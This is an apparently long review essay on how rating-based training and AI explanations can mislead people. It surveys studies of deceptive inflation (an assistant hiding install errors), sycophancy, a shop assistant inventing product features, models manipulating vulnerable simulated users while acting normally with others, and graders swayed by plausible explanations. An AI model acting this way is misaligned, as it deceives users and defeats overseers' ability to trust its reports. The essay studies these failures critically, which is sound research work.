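Raters often cannot see the information they need to judge an output, as happened by accident with the cut stories. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves what training does in that case. In one example, an assistant installs software while a person reads the log. If an installation fails, the log shows an error, but the assistant can add a command that hides error messages. When the log shows nothing, the person has to guess whether the assistant skipped the step or tried, failed and hid the error. If she tends to assume it skipped the step, hiding errors earns a better rating than showing them.

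For any way of behaving, let J be its true average value and J_obs the value it appears to have to the rater. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which she overestimates it and E⁻ the average amount by which she underestimates it. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

Suppose the behavior that looks best differs from the behavior that is truly best. The one that looks best has a higher J_obs but a lower J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. The rater must therefore overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation, as when the assistant hides its errors. They call the second overjustification, meaning that the assistant wastes effort on looking good. In another of their examples, it fills the log with detail that the person would rather not read, because she would otherwise doubt that it had done the work.

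The theorem assumes unlimited ratings, perfect training and a rater whose choices follow consistently from her beliefs. Under those assumptions, one of the two problems must occur whenever the best-looking behavior is not the best, but the theorem gives no estimate of how large the problem will be. If the rater guesses well enough about what she cannot see, the best-looking behavior is also the best and the problem disappears. Lang and colleagues also tried giving the training software information about what the rater could and could not see. This produced the best behavior in three of four simple simulated cases where ordinary training had failed.

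In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured a large effect in a setting of this kind, an invented online shop. A customer wants a certain feature, such as 5G, but can see only the prices. The assistant can see a table of the products' features. The experimenters varied whether the table listed the cheapest product as having the feature, listed it as lacking the feature, or gave no information about it. They compared Llama 3 before and after training that rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction.

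| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the feature, before training | Claimed the feature, after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Unlike the model in the reading task, this one had the facts. When the table showed that a feature was missing, the trained model still claimed it was present about two-thirds of the time. Liang and colleagues also put the same questions to the model in multiple-choice form and recorded the probability it gave each answer. They concluded from these probabilities that training had left the model's information mostly intact but had weakened the connection between that information and its answers to customers.

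The term "bullshit" comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that is indifferent to truth. The result is striking, but the training setup made it likely, because the reward depended on how satisfied a customer felt before she had used the product. The model was also small, with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). A shop that collected ratings a month after delivery would reward its assistant much less for inventing features.

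### Sycophancy

Raters may also reward a model for agreeing with them. A model is sycophantic if it tells a user what she believes or wants to hear when it should correct her. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found that several chatbots of the time did this. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

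To test whether human feedback encouraged this, they took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic training dataset. GPT-4 labeled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest influences, though raters also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

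Sharma and colleagues then tested answers to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the persuasive answer below a correction that explained why the user was wrong, so it seems to favor explanation as much as agreement. On the hardest misconceptions, though, it still scored the persuasive answer above the explained correction 45% of the time. Human raters without internet access also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

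Sharma and colleagues got the persuasive answers by telling a model to write them and picking the best of 4,096 attempts, so these answers were not typical. When they used the same reward model to choose among ordinary answers, two kinds of sycophancy decreased. Some kinds increased while Claude 2 was being trained with reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when this stage began, so human feedback was not the only cause.

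Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training increases or reduces sycophancy. In the ideal version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and then rescales, where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly the developer trains. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time, and agreeing answers always score half a point more than correcting ones. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.5β), so the model agrees 41% of the time at β = 1 and 54% at β = 2. If correcting answers score half a point more instead, the model agrees only 14% of the time at β = 2. Because training multiplies existing probabilities, a model that never agreed with the false belief before training would still never agree with it afterward.

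It is therefore crucial whether reward models score agreeing answers higher than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made the model more sycophantic on these questions and less so on the rest, as the theory predicts. This split may be why Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects.

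Agreement is good when the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, allowed for this in three large sets of human preferences by having an AI grader label whether each user's claim deserved agreement. Overall, raters preferred agreement only weakly. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points for Chatbot Arena and 1.5 for Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

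There were exceptions. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, visitors to Chatbot Arena favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favored the less agreeable one. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people are more likely to reward agreement when they rate answers to their own prompts, because they may share the mistake in the prompt. The Chatbot Arena figure fits this explanation, but the datasets differ in many other ways, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on them to see the effect of these preferences.

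In tests of 14 finished models on prompts designed to draw out unwarranted agreement, the rate of such agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a short profile of the user before the question raised the rate in every model, by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o mini. The range suggests that developers can largely avoid this kind of sycophancy, at least in single replies to invented users.

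### Users' ratings and deliberate training for persuasion

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback can teach a model to mislead, but distinguish between feedback from paid annotators and feedback from users. Annotators follow instructions, and their employer can check their work, give them more time or train them to look for mistakes. Users click a thumbs-up for whatever reason they like, often before they know whether the answer was any good. The shop experiment resembles training on users' ratings. Chatbot Arena falls in between, since its voters are users but vote on a site built for comparing models.

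In the best-known real case, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that had made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI blamed the problem on giving too much weight to short-term feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had demonstrated the danger in simulation a few months earlier, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulation. The models learned to manipulate those users and behave normally with everyone else, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this.

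In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained models to persuade. In three experiments with nearly 77,000 participants, 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues. The training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. The researchers also checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and found that the methods that increased persuasion systematically reduced accuracy.

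This is the clearest evidence of a trade-off between persuading and being right, because it comes from real people and a very large number of checked claims. It does not show that the false claims were what persuaded people. The models were most persuasive when they filled their arguments with information, and a model that makes more claims quickly may get more of them wrong. The experiments also measured changes in political opinion, not whether raters thought an answer was correct. A company that trains a chatbot to be helpful is not trying to change anyone's politics, so we cannot assume the trade-off is the same size in ordinary RLHF.

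### Automatic checks and AI graders

If human raters are the source of the problem, developers could try training models without them. For some tasks, software can check the answer, for example by running a program or comparing a number with the known solution. Wen and colleagues tried this by retraining their models with true correctness as the reward. Correctness rose, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose far less than it had when the rewards were imperfect proxies for correctness. On the reading task, the explanations were generally unconvincing and left graders unsure, because the training had rewarded only the choice of answer.

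Training with automatic checks works only as well as the checks. The programming proxy in the main experiment was also automatic, but it consisted of the two easiest tests, and models learned to write programs that passed easy tests and failed hard ones. Checking the final answer also doesn't make the explanation faithful. And software can't look up the answers to many questions, such as whether a contract is fair, or why Marta's car won't start if nobody has inspected it.

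For such questions, developers increasingly use other AI models as graders. These are cheap and don't get tired, but a developer has to tell them what to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for 20 desirable values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. For social harmony, Claude Opus wrote that the grader should reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers trained one small model on instructions that emphasized it and another on instructions that emphasized its opposite.

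After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time and the second 36.9%. The difference was small, but it went in the same direction for all 20 values and had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10. However, the researchers had picked these 20 from a list of 3,602 values because they seemed likely to make a grader favor sycophancy. With 20 values chosen at random, some instructions increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

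Plausible explanations can sway both people and AI graders. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that can read images. Each model judged whether a proposed answer to a question about an image, such as a chart or a medical scan, was right. The researchers kept the answer the same and varied the explanation that came with it.

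Without an explanation, the graders rejected 42.4% of wrong answers on average. When the same answers came with an ordinary explanation, the graders rejected 29.7%. Explanations written with 41 persuasion techniques, from threats to dense information, had about the same effect as ordinary ones. Generic text that gave no reasons for the particular answer did not make the graders more lenient, so the effect was not due to the extra text alone.

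The rate at which graders rejected correct answers also fell, from 23.3% to 12.6%. Cai and colleagues conclude that explanations made the graders more lenient without clearly changing how well they could tell right from wrong. The graders' overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so a developer who tracked only that figure would hardly notice a problem.

The consequences for training could still be serious. At these average rates, a model that is always right but never explains itself would pass 76.7% of the time, while a model that is right half the time and always explains itself would pass (87.4 + 70.3) / 2 = 78.9% of the time. Training on such graders would teach a model to explain itself before it taught it to be right. Once the model explained every answer, being right would raise an answer's chance of passing by only 17 percentage points. Cai and colleagues did not train any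 models on these verdicts, so these effects are inferred from their figures.

Graders also varied widely around the average. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation and 67.7% with one. With that grader, the model that is always right but gives no explanations would pass about 90% of the time, and the model that is half right but gives explanations would pass about 61% of the time. Explanations swayed the smaller open models most, but they misled even strong graders on easy questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered a set of easy questions perfectly by itself, yet its rejection rate for wrong answers to those questions fell by 6.2 percentage points when a persuasive explanation was attached.

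Simple instructions helped some graders. Telling graders to be conservative raised their rejection rate for wrong answers by about a quarter on average, and having them answer the question themselves before judging raised it by 13%. The conservative instruction raised the rate by 22.7 points for Gemma 3-12B but slightly lowered it for InternVL3.5-8B. A developer would therefore have to test each grader on wrong answers with good explanations before using it in training.

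## Experiments on AI explanations and overreliance

Cai and colleagues found that the AI graders they tested rejected fewer wrong answers when the answers came with an explanation. Experiments with people began earlier and have less consistent results. Explanations led people to accept more of an AI's mistakes in several experiments but helped them catch mistakes in others.

### The standard experiment

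Participants see a case, such as an exam question, and an AI's answer to it. Some participants, chosen at random, also see an explanation. Each participant then gives an answer, and the experimenter compares how often the two groups followed the AI when it was right and when it was wrong. Because the groups were assigned at random, a large difference between them is probably due to the explanations.

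For questions with two options, a participant's score depends on three numbers. If a is the share of AI answers that are right, r is the share of right answers she follows and w is the share of wrong answers she follows, then

score = ar + (1 − a)(1 − w).

Suppose an explanation makes her more willing to follow any answer, raising both r and w by 10 percentage points. Her score does not change if the AI is right half the time, but it rises by 4 points if the AI is right 70% of the time and by 9 points if it is right 95% of the time. The benefit of the same change in behavior therefore depends on how accurate the AI is.

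Researchers can measure overreliance only when the AI makes mistakes, so they usually make it wrong much more often than a good chatbot would be. If 40 people each answer 20 questions with an AI that is right 95% of the time, the experimenter gets only 40 responses to wrong answers. If the AI is right half the time, she gets 400. In the experiments below, the AI got between a fifth and a half of the questions wrong.

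The AI's frequent errors make these experiments unlike normal use. Someone who keeps seeing mistakes may become suspicious and start checking. The sensible strategy also changes, because on two-option questions an AI that is right half the time is no better than a coin flip. The experiments are good for comparing two ways of presenting an answer, but their rates of overreliance are not sound estimates for everyday chatbot use.

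If the AI is much more accurate than the participants, anything that makes them follow its advice more often will raise their scores, and the experimenter may mistake obedience for understanding. Many researchers therefore choose an AI about as accurate as the participants.

### Early results

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had people answer three sets of questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not increase the improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

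Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested explanations from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. They asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims using Wikipedia, with the aim of making them hard to verify. The participants were split into five groups of 16, and each group got a different kind of help. ChatGPT's verdict was right on 78% of the claims.

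| What participants saw with the claim | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, participants who read ChatGPT's explanations were about as accurate as those who read the passages (74% against 73%), and they took about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they did worse than people with no help. Participants who read arguments for both sides were misled less often by ChatGPT's mistakes, but they were also less accurate when it was right.

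The value of the explanations depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the percentages in the table stayed the same, readers of explanations would score higher than readers of passages whenever ChatGPT was right on more than about 70% of claims. If it was right on 95%, readers of explanations would score 84% and readers of passages 78%. Explanations would still be a bad choice where accepting one false claim does more harm than rejecting several true ones.

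The experiment also had no group that saw ChatGPT's verdict without its explanation, so the wrong verdicts alone, rather than the plausibility of the explanations, might have caused much of the damage. Participants did often write that an explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, but others said they knew nothing about the topic and simply trusted ChatGPT.

### Plausible reasons and real reasons

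An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the model's reasoning. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives an example in which a model judges whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" makes sense. Silva is a soccer player. When option B was "plausible", the model chose B and explained that throw-ins are common in soccer. When the experimenters swapped the options so that B was "implausible", the model chose B again and explained that midfielders like Silva don't usually take throws.

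Each explanation would look reasonable to someone who knew little about soccer and saw only that one. The order of the options seems to have influenced the answer, but neither explanation mentions it.

Agarwal and colleagues describe other tests for unfaithful explanations, in which researchers cut off a model's written reasoning partway or insert a mistake into it, then see whether the final answer changes. If it does not, the model may have reached the answer independently of its written reasoning. None of these tests shows the model's actual reasoning directly, and Agarwal and colleagues say that researchers have not agreed on how to measure faithfulness. They also argue that developers overemphasize plausibility, partly because users want explanations that are easy to follow, but they do not test this claim in an experiment.

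An explanation can be faithful, meaning that it describes how the model actually reached its answer, even when the answer is wrong, and a good argument for a right answer can be unfaithful. Suppose a model has memorized that the solution to 2x + 5 = 15 is 5 but writes out the algebra as if it had solved the equation. The explanation is unfaithful, but a reader can still check the answer by substituting 5 for x. To judge this one answer, she needs an explanation she can check. Faithfulness matters more if she wants to predict how the model will do on the next equation, as it did for the radiologist whose software had learned to read the labels on X-rays.

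Most experiments on reliance test plausible explanations and reveal little about faithful ones. Experimenters often choose an answer and then ask a model to justify it, or take the explanation from a human expert, who cannot know why a model chose its answer.

### When readers have little to check

Unfamiliar exam questions are a good test of how an explanation's appearance affects readers, because most readers can't judge the explanation independently. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people three language models' answers to such questions and to trivia questions, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models gave to possible answers.

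They then measured how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' probabilities scored between 75% and 78%, but people who had read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 59–60%. The probabilities contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed hardly any of it to readers.

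Steyvers and colleagues next varied the length of the explanations. Long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave no reasons, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident in an answer when it came with a short explanation than when it came without reasons, and a long explanation made them more confident still. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 54% with long explanations and 57% with none. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins had found that people are more satisfied with longer explanations, and this experiment shows that length can also make them more confident in an answer.

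People also gave much lower ratings to answers that began "I am not sure" than to those that began "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues simulated a more honest model by keeping only the ratings where the opening matched the model's confidence. In these ratings, people were better at recognizing which answers were likely to be right.

However, their own answers to the exam questions did not improve. Across the exam experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Participants could learn that an answer was doubtful and still not know a better one.

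Readers who see only a news headline also have little to check. In one experiment in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI's verdict and could revise their rating. About half saw only "This is true" or "This is false", and the rest also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. Half the verdicts were wrong. For example, GPT-3 supported a made-up announcement by Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, by describing a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh.

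Wrong verdicts without explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding explanations increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. The verdicts therefore had the larger effect, but the explanations made the harm substantially worse. Both groups saw verdicts and only one saw explanations, a comparison missing from the experiment by Si and colleagues.

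Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This result gives the paper its title, but they had not preregistered the comparison, or committed to it before collecting data. The difference may also partly reflect people's initial ratings. Suppose someone correctly rates a true headline 4. An honest AI can raise her rating by only one point, while a deceptive one can lower it by three. The deceptive AI can therefore change her rating more even if its explanation is no more convincing.

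When a headline was false, people believed the AI less if its explanation did not logically support its verdict, even if the explanation sounded relevant. When the AI called a true headline false, this flaw made no significant difference. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were somewhat more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation, but the experimenters did not test what these people knew.

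The researchers also generated several explanations for each headline, ranked them with software and checked the best ones by hand, so the results show the effect that selected deceptive explanations can have, not the effect of typical chatbot mistakes. Their 2024 preprint also included about 600 people who rated trivia statements, bringing the total to 1,192 participants. It gives "The black box in a plane is black" as an example of a true statement and labels as deceptive the explanation that the box is bright orange. Flight recorders are orange, so that explanation was correct. This item doesn't affect the 2025 results, which come from the headlines alone, but it does show how easily people can mislabel true information.

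### More persuasive wording

If plausibility causes overreliance, a more persuasive explanation should cause more of it. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues tested this with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). Participants predicted either whether a student had passed a class or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. They saw a table of facts, such as the student's absences and weekly study time, and a prediction from GPT-4o. One group saw only these, while the other three also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each of the 20 decisions, participants learned the right answer.

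The researchers preregistered three predictions: more persuasive explanations would lower accuracy, increase reliance, and make people's confidence a worse guide to whether they were right. Neither accuracy nor the match between confidence and accuracy differed significantly between the groups, so the first and third predictions were not supported.

People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none (p = 0.03). The increase for the persuasive style fell just short of significance, and the extremely persuasive explanations did not raise reliance any further, possibly because readers found their exaggerated and manipulative language off-putting. In this experiment, having an explanation affected reliance more than how persuasive its style was.

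In analyses they had not planned, the researchers found that explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions as much as on right ones, and in some groups more. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. People also took longer to decide after the extremely persuasive explanations, even though timing began only once the whole text had appeared. In the groups with persuasive or extremely persuasive explanations, 23% of participants did better than the AI, compared with 31% in the other two groups, but this difference was not significant. These exploratory results can help guide another experiment, but making enough comparisons will produce some patterns by chance.

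The explanations may have had an effect even though accuracy did not change. GPT-4o was right on roughly 70% of the cases. If explanations raised reliance on its right and wrong predictions by 5 points each, the final score would rise by only 2 points under the formula. A comparison between groups of 80 people making 20 decisions each could easily fail to detect that.

In this task, a wrong prediction can also come from sensible reasoning. Given a 17-year-old who wants to go to university, has never failed a class and has missed only two days, GPT-4o would probably predict a pass and give these facts as reasons. If the student failed, the prediction would be wrong, but an intelligent reader would have made the same mistake. By contrast, an AI's wrong answer to a logic question contains an error that someone could find.

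### Explanations that helped people catch mistakes

Explanations had their best result on logic questions. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 university students ten questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Each question asked them to draw a conclusion from a short argument or find a flaw in it. ChatGPT-5 had answered six of the ten correctly and four incorrectly. All the students saw its answers, but each group of 20 received different additional help. In the table, a student recovers if she rejects a wrong answer from ChatGPT-5 and picks the right one.

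| Additional help | Followed right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanations | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanations | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's stated probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students scored 24 points higher with ChatGPT-5's explanations than with its answers alone. About 16 of those points came from following more of its right answers and 8 from correcting more of its wrong ones. Only the students who saw explanations did better than ChatGPT-5 itself, which scored 60%. If the explanations had simply made students more likely to follow ChatGPT-5, they would have corrected fewer of its wrong answers.

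The prompt may help explain this success. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to write a sentence or two about each of the four answer choices, not just defend the one it chose. Students could compare these comments with the argument they were reading. Even when the model chose wrongly, its comment on the right answer may have been useful.

The result needs a larger replication. Students recovered from the AI's mistakes in 38 of 80 responses with explanations and 22 of 80 without, all to the same four questions. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic, to two decimal places, for differences in recovery and in accuracy. A copying error seems more likely than a coincidence, so the statistical support for the gain in recovery is uncertain, although the raw percentages do match the reported scores. Even with explanations, students failed to correct more than half of the AI's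 mistakes.

The same researchers got a different result with visual puzzles. Each puzzle showed a grid of patterns with one missing, and participants chose the missing pattern from eight options. In the first experiment, 27 students answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. Some explanations were text from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and others were heat maps from a smaller program.

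| Stage | Correct | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After seeing the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After seeing the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made students more accurate, but their confidence rose only after they read the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. The argument about plausibility predicts this pattern. However, the rise in confidence was small and may have come simply from considering the puzzle a third time, since the experiment had no group that reconsidered its answers without an explanation.

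In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 100 students different kinds of help with such puzzles. Those who worked alone got 24.6% right, and those who saw an AI's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5%, depending on what else they saw. Adding text, a heat map or probabilities to the answer made no significant difference. Students who read Claude's explanations recovered from 16.2% of its mistakes, and those who saw another program's probabilities recovered from 37.5%, but recovery rates across all the groups with AI help did not differ significantly (p = 0.055). The groups had also solved different puzzles, with answers from different models.

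### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that the effort of checking explanations accounts for many of the cases in which they failed to reduce overreliance. To check a written explanation of a visual puzzle, for example, the reader has to translate every sentence back into shapes. In their view, people choose between relying on the AI and engaging with the task, either by checking the AI's answer or by working out their own. They weigh the effort each option takes against its likely benefit. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking much easier than it would otherwise be.

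They tested this in five experiments with a total of 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. Someone who guesses among four exits will agree with a wrong AI only a quarter of the time, so guessing is less likely to be mistaken for overreliance than it would be with two. The simulated AI gave the right exit 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to the exit it suggested, and when that exit was wrong, the path went through a wall.

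In small mazes, the highlighted path made no difference to overreliance, because people could easily solve the maze themselves. In the largest mazes, 50 squares on each side, it reduced overreliance, because tracing the path and looking for a wall was much easier than solving the maze. The researchers had also expected a benefit in medium mazes, with 25 squares on each side, but did not find one.

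Some participants then received the same kind of path in words, such as "left, up, right, up". The information was the same, but they had to match each word to a square. They accepted more wrong answers than participants who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as those who received no explanation.

To see how low overreliance could go, the researchers made the mistakes obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong answers. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, and the color change nearly identified the mistakes for them, but the result shows that people do reject an AI's answers when the mistakes are obvious enough.

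Vasconcelos and colleagues also found less overreliance when a right answer paid 50 cents than when it paid one cent. Suppose a participant thinks the AI is wrong 20% of the time and that checking will always lead her to the right answer. Checking then gains her an average of 10 cents with the larger payment and a fifth of a cent with the smaller one. In the last experiment, the researchers tried to measure how much money an explanation was worth to people. People valued explanations more when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to follow.

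Weick also thought that people settle for a plausible account, but Vasconcelos and colleagues treat settling as a choice that depends on effort and reward. The two views are compatible, since checking is harder when time is short, but the newer one makes predictions that experiments can test. One worrying implication is that people have good reason to check a more accurate AI less. If the AI in the example were wrong 5% of the time, checking for a 50-cent reward would gain only 2.5 cents on average, even though each mistake people accepted would still cost them as much.

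Mazes are an unusually favorable case for AI explanations because the simulated AI's mistakes were visible in its explanation. A chatbot's explanation can be easy to read but hard to check, because it can be wrong without an obvious flaw. Someone who checks each sentence may find a true fact about batteries, a true fact about cold weather and a false conclusion.

### Why the results differ

The experiments use different models, participants and measures, so we can't simply average their results. But much of the disagreement makes sense given what readers could check the explanations against.

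| Task | What the reader could check against | Effect of adding an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large mazes, highlighted path | The maze on the screen | Fewer wrong answers accepted |
| Large mazes, path in words | The same maze, with much more effort | No clear change |
| LSAT questions, comments on every option | The argument and the answer choices | More right answers followed and more mistakes corrected |
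| Visual puzzles, mostly text or heat maps | The puzzle, with much more effort | No gain in accuracy |
| Students' grades and people's incomes | A table of facts, but not the outcome | More reliance, with no significant change in accuracy |
| News headlines | Only the reader's own knowledge | Wrong verdicts did more harm |
| Exam and trivia questions | Mostly the reader's own knowledge | More confidence, but no better judgment |

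Explanations reduced the harm from mistakes only in the mazes and on the LSAT, where readers had everything they needed to test the explanations and could do so with reasonable effort. This pattern fits the theory about the effort of checking, but only the maze experiments varied that effort while keeping the task the same. The other rows come from tasks that differ in many ways.

The LSAT results also show that being able to check an explanation is not enough to prevent overreliance. Bansal and colleagues included LSAT questions among their tasks and found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, right or wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggested that checking an explanation of a reading question takes about as much effort as answering the question. Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from the earlier experiment, and these helped much less than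 ChatGPT-5's. ChatGPT-5's explanations may have helped more because they covered every answer choice, which lets readers compare options without having to think of the objections themselves. But they could also have been clearer or better argued, and the experiment did not separate these possibilities.

Si and colleagues give some support to the idea that comparison helps. When participants caught ChatGPT's mistakes from an ordinary explanation, their most common clue was that the explanation contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim about a man's death and burial false and then gave facts that supported it. Explanations for both sides gave readers more to compare and protected them from ChatGPT's mistakes, but also made them doubt right answers. The LSAT students did not have this problem, perhaps because they could also see which answer the AI preferred and could check the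 answers against the original argument.

An explanation seems to increase reliance only if it looks like a reason for the answer. In the maze experiments, overreliance was about the same with a written list of directions as with no explanation. Once the text looks like a reason, a more persuasive style may add little. In this respect, the people in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues resembled Cai and colleagues' AI graders.

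Marusich and colleagues mainly varied the style of explanations based on the same table of facts. The reading task used by Wen and colleagues suggests that better-constructed arguments may still be more dangerous than dramatic ones. Readers can discount a sales pitch, but they have no reason to discount a calm, coherent paragraph unless they can check what it says.

Marta's chatbot gave her four paragraphs of this sort. They explained why the battery was likely to be at fault, but not what she would see if it wasn't. One more sentence, giving the meter reading that would rule out the battery and what to test next, would have made the explanation easier to check and less reassuring. The LSAT and maze experiments suggest that this sentence would have helped her, provided she had a meter and thought a few minutes' work was worthwhile to avoid buying a battery she might not need.

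## Experiments on AI advice in conversation

Many wrong accounts are never put to a test as clear as the second breakdown of Marta's car. People might still be protected if experience taught them which advice to doubt, or if true claims persuaded them more easily than false ones. Researchers have tested both possibilities by having people talk with chatbots that argue for right and wrong answers.

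### Learning from feedback

The feedback study by Jones and colleagues consists of four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. The researchers had chosen questions that people tend to get wrong, and 90 students in a trial run averaged 47% correct, slightly worse than guessing. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day was half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, but day 5 is tempting.

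The participant then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the advisor argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, which established its record. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie. The table shows how many people switched to the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation, depending on the advisor's record.

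| Experiment | Average confidence beforehand | Advisor always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: feedback | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: no feedback | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: feedback | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: no feedback | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: feedback, AI advisor | 90% | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: feedback, human advisor | 90% | 51% | 45% | – |

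In Experiment 1, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. The fifth conversation was about a question they were very unsure of, and 61% followed an advisor that had just been wrong four times in a row. Some would have switched anyway, since the researchers estimated that a person with confidence c changes her mind by chance with probability (1 − c)/2, or 40% for someone who is 20% confident. The advisor was right in about half of these last conversations, so following it was not always a mistake.

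Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who got no feedback, and the advisor's record made no difference.

In Experiment 3, a harder test, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. The fifth conversation was about the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the advisor argued for a wrong answer whatever its record. By the same formula, fewer than 3% of students would have switched by chance. With feedback, the advisor with a good record persuaded about three times as many students as the one with a bad record. Without feedback, the difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

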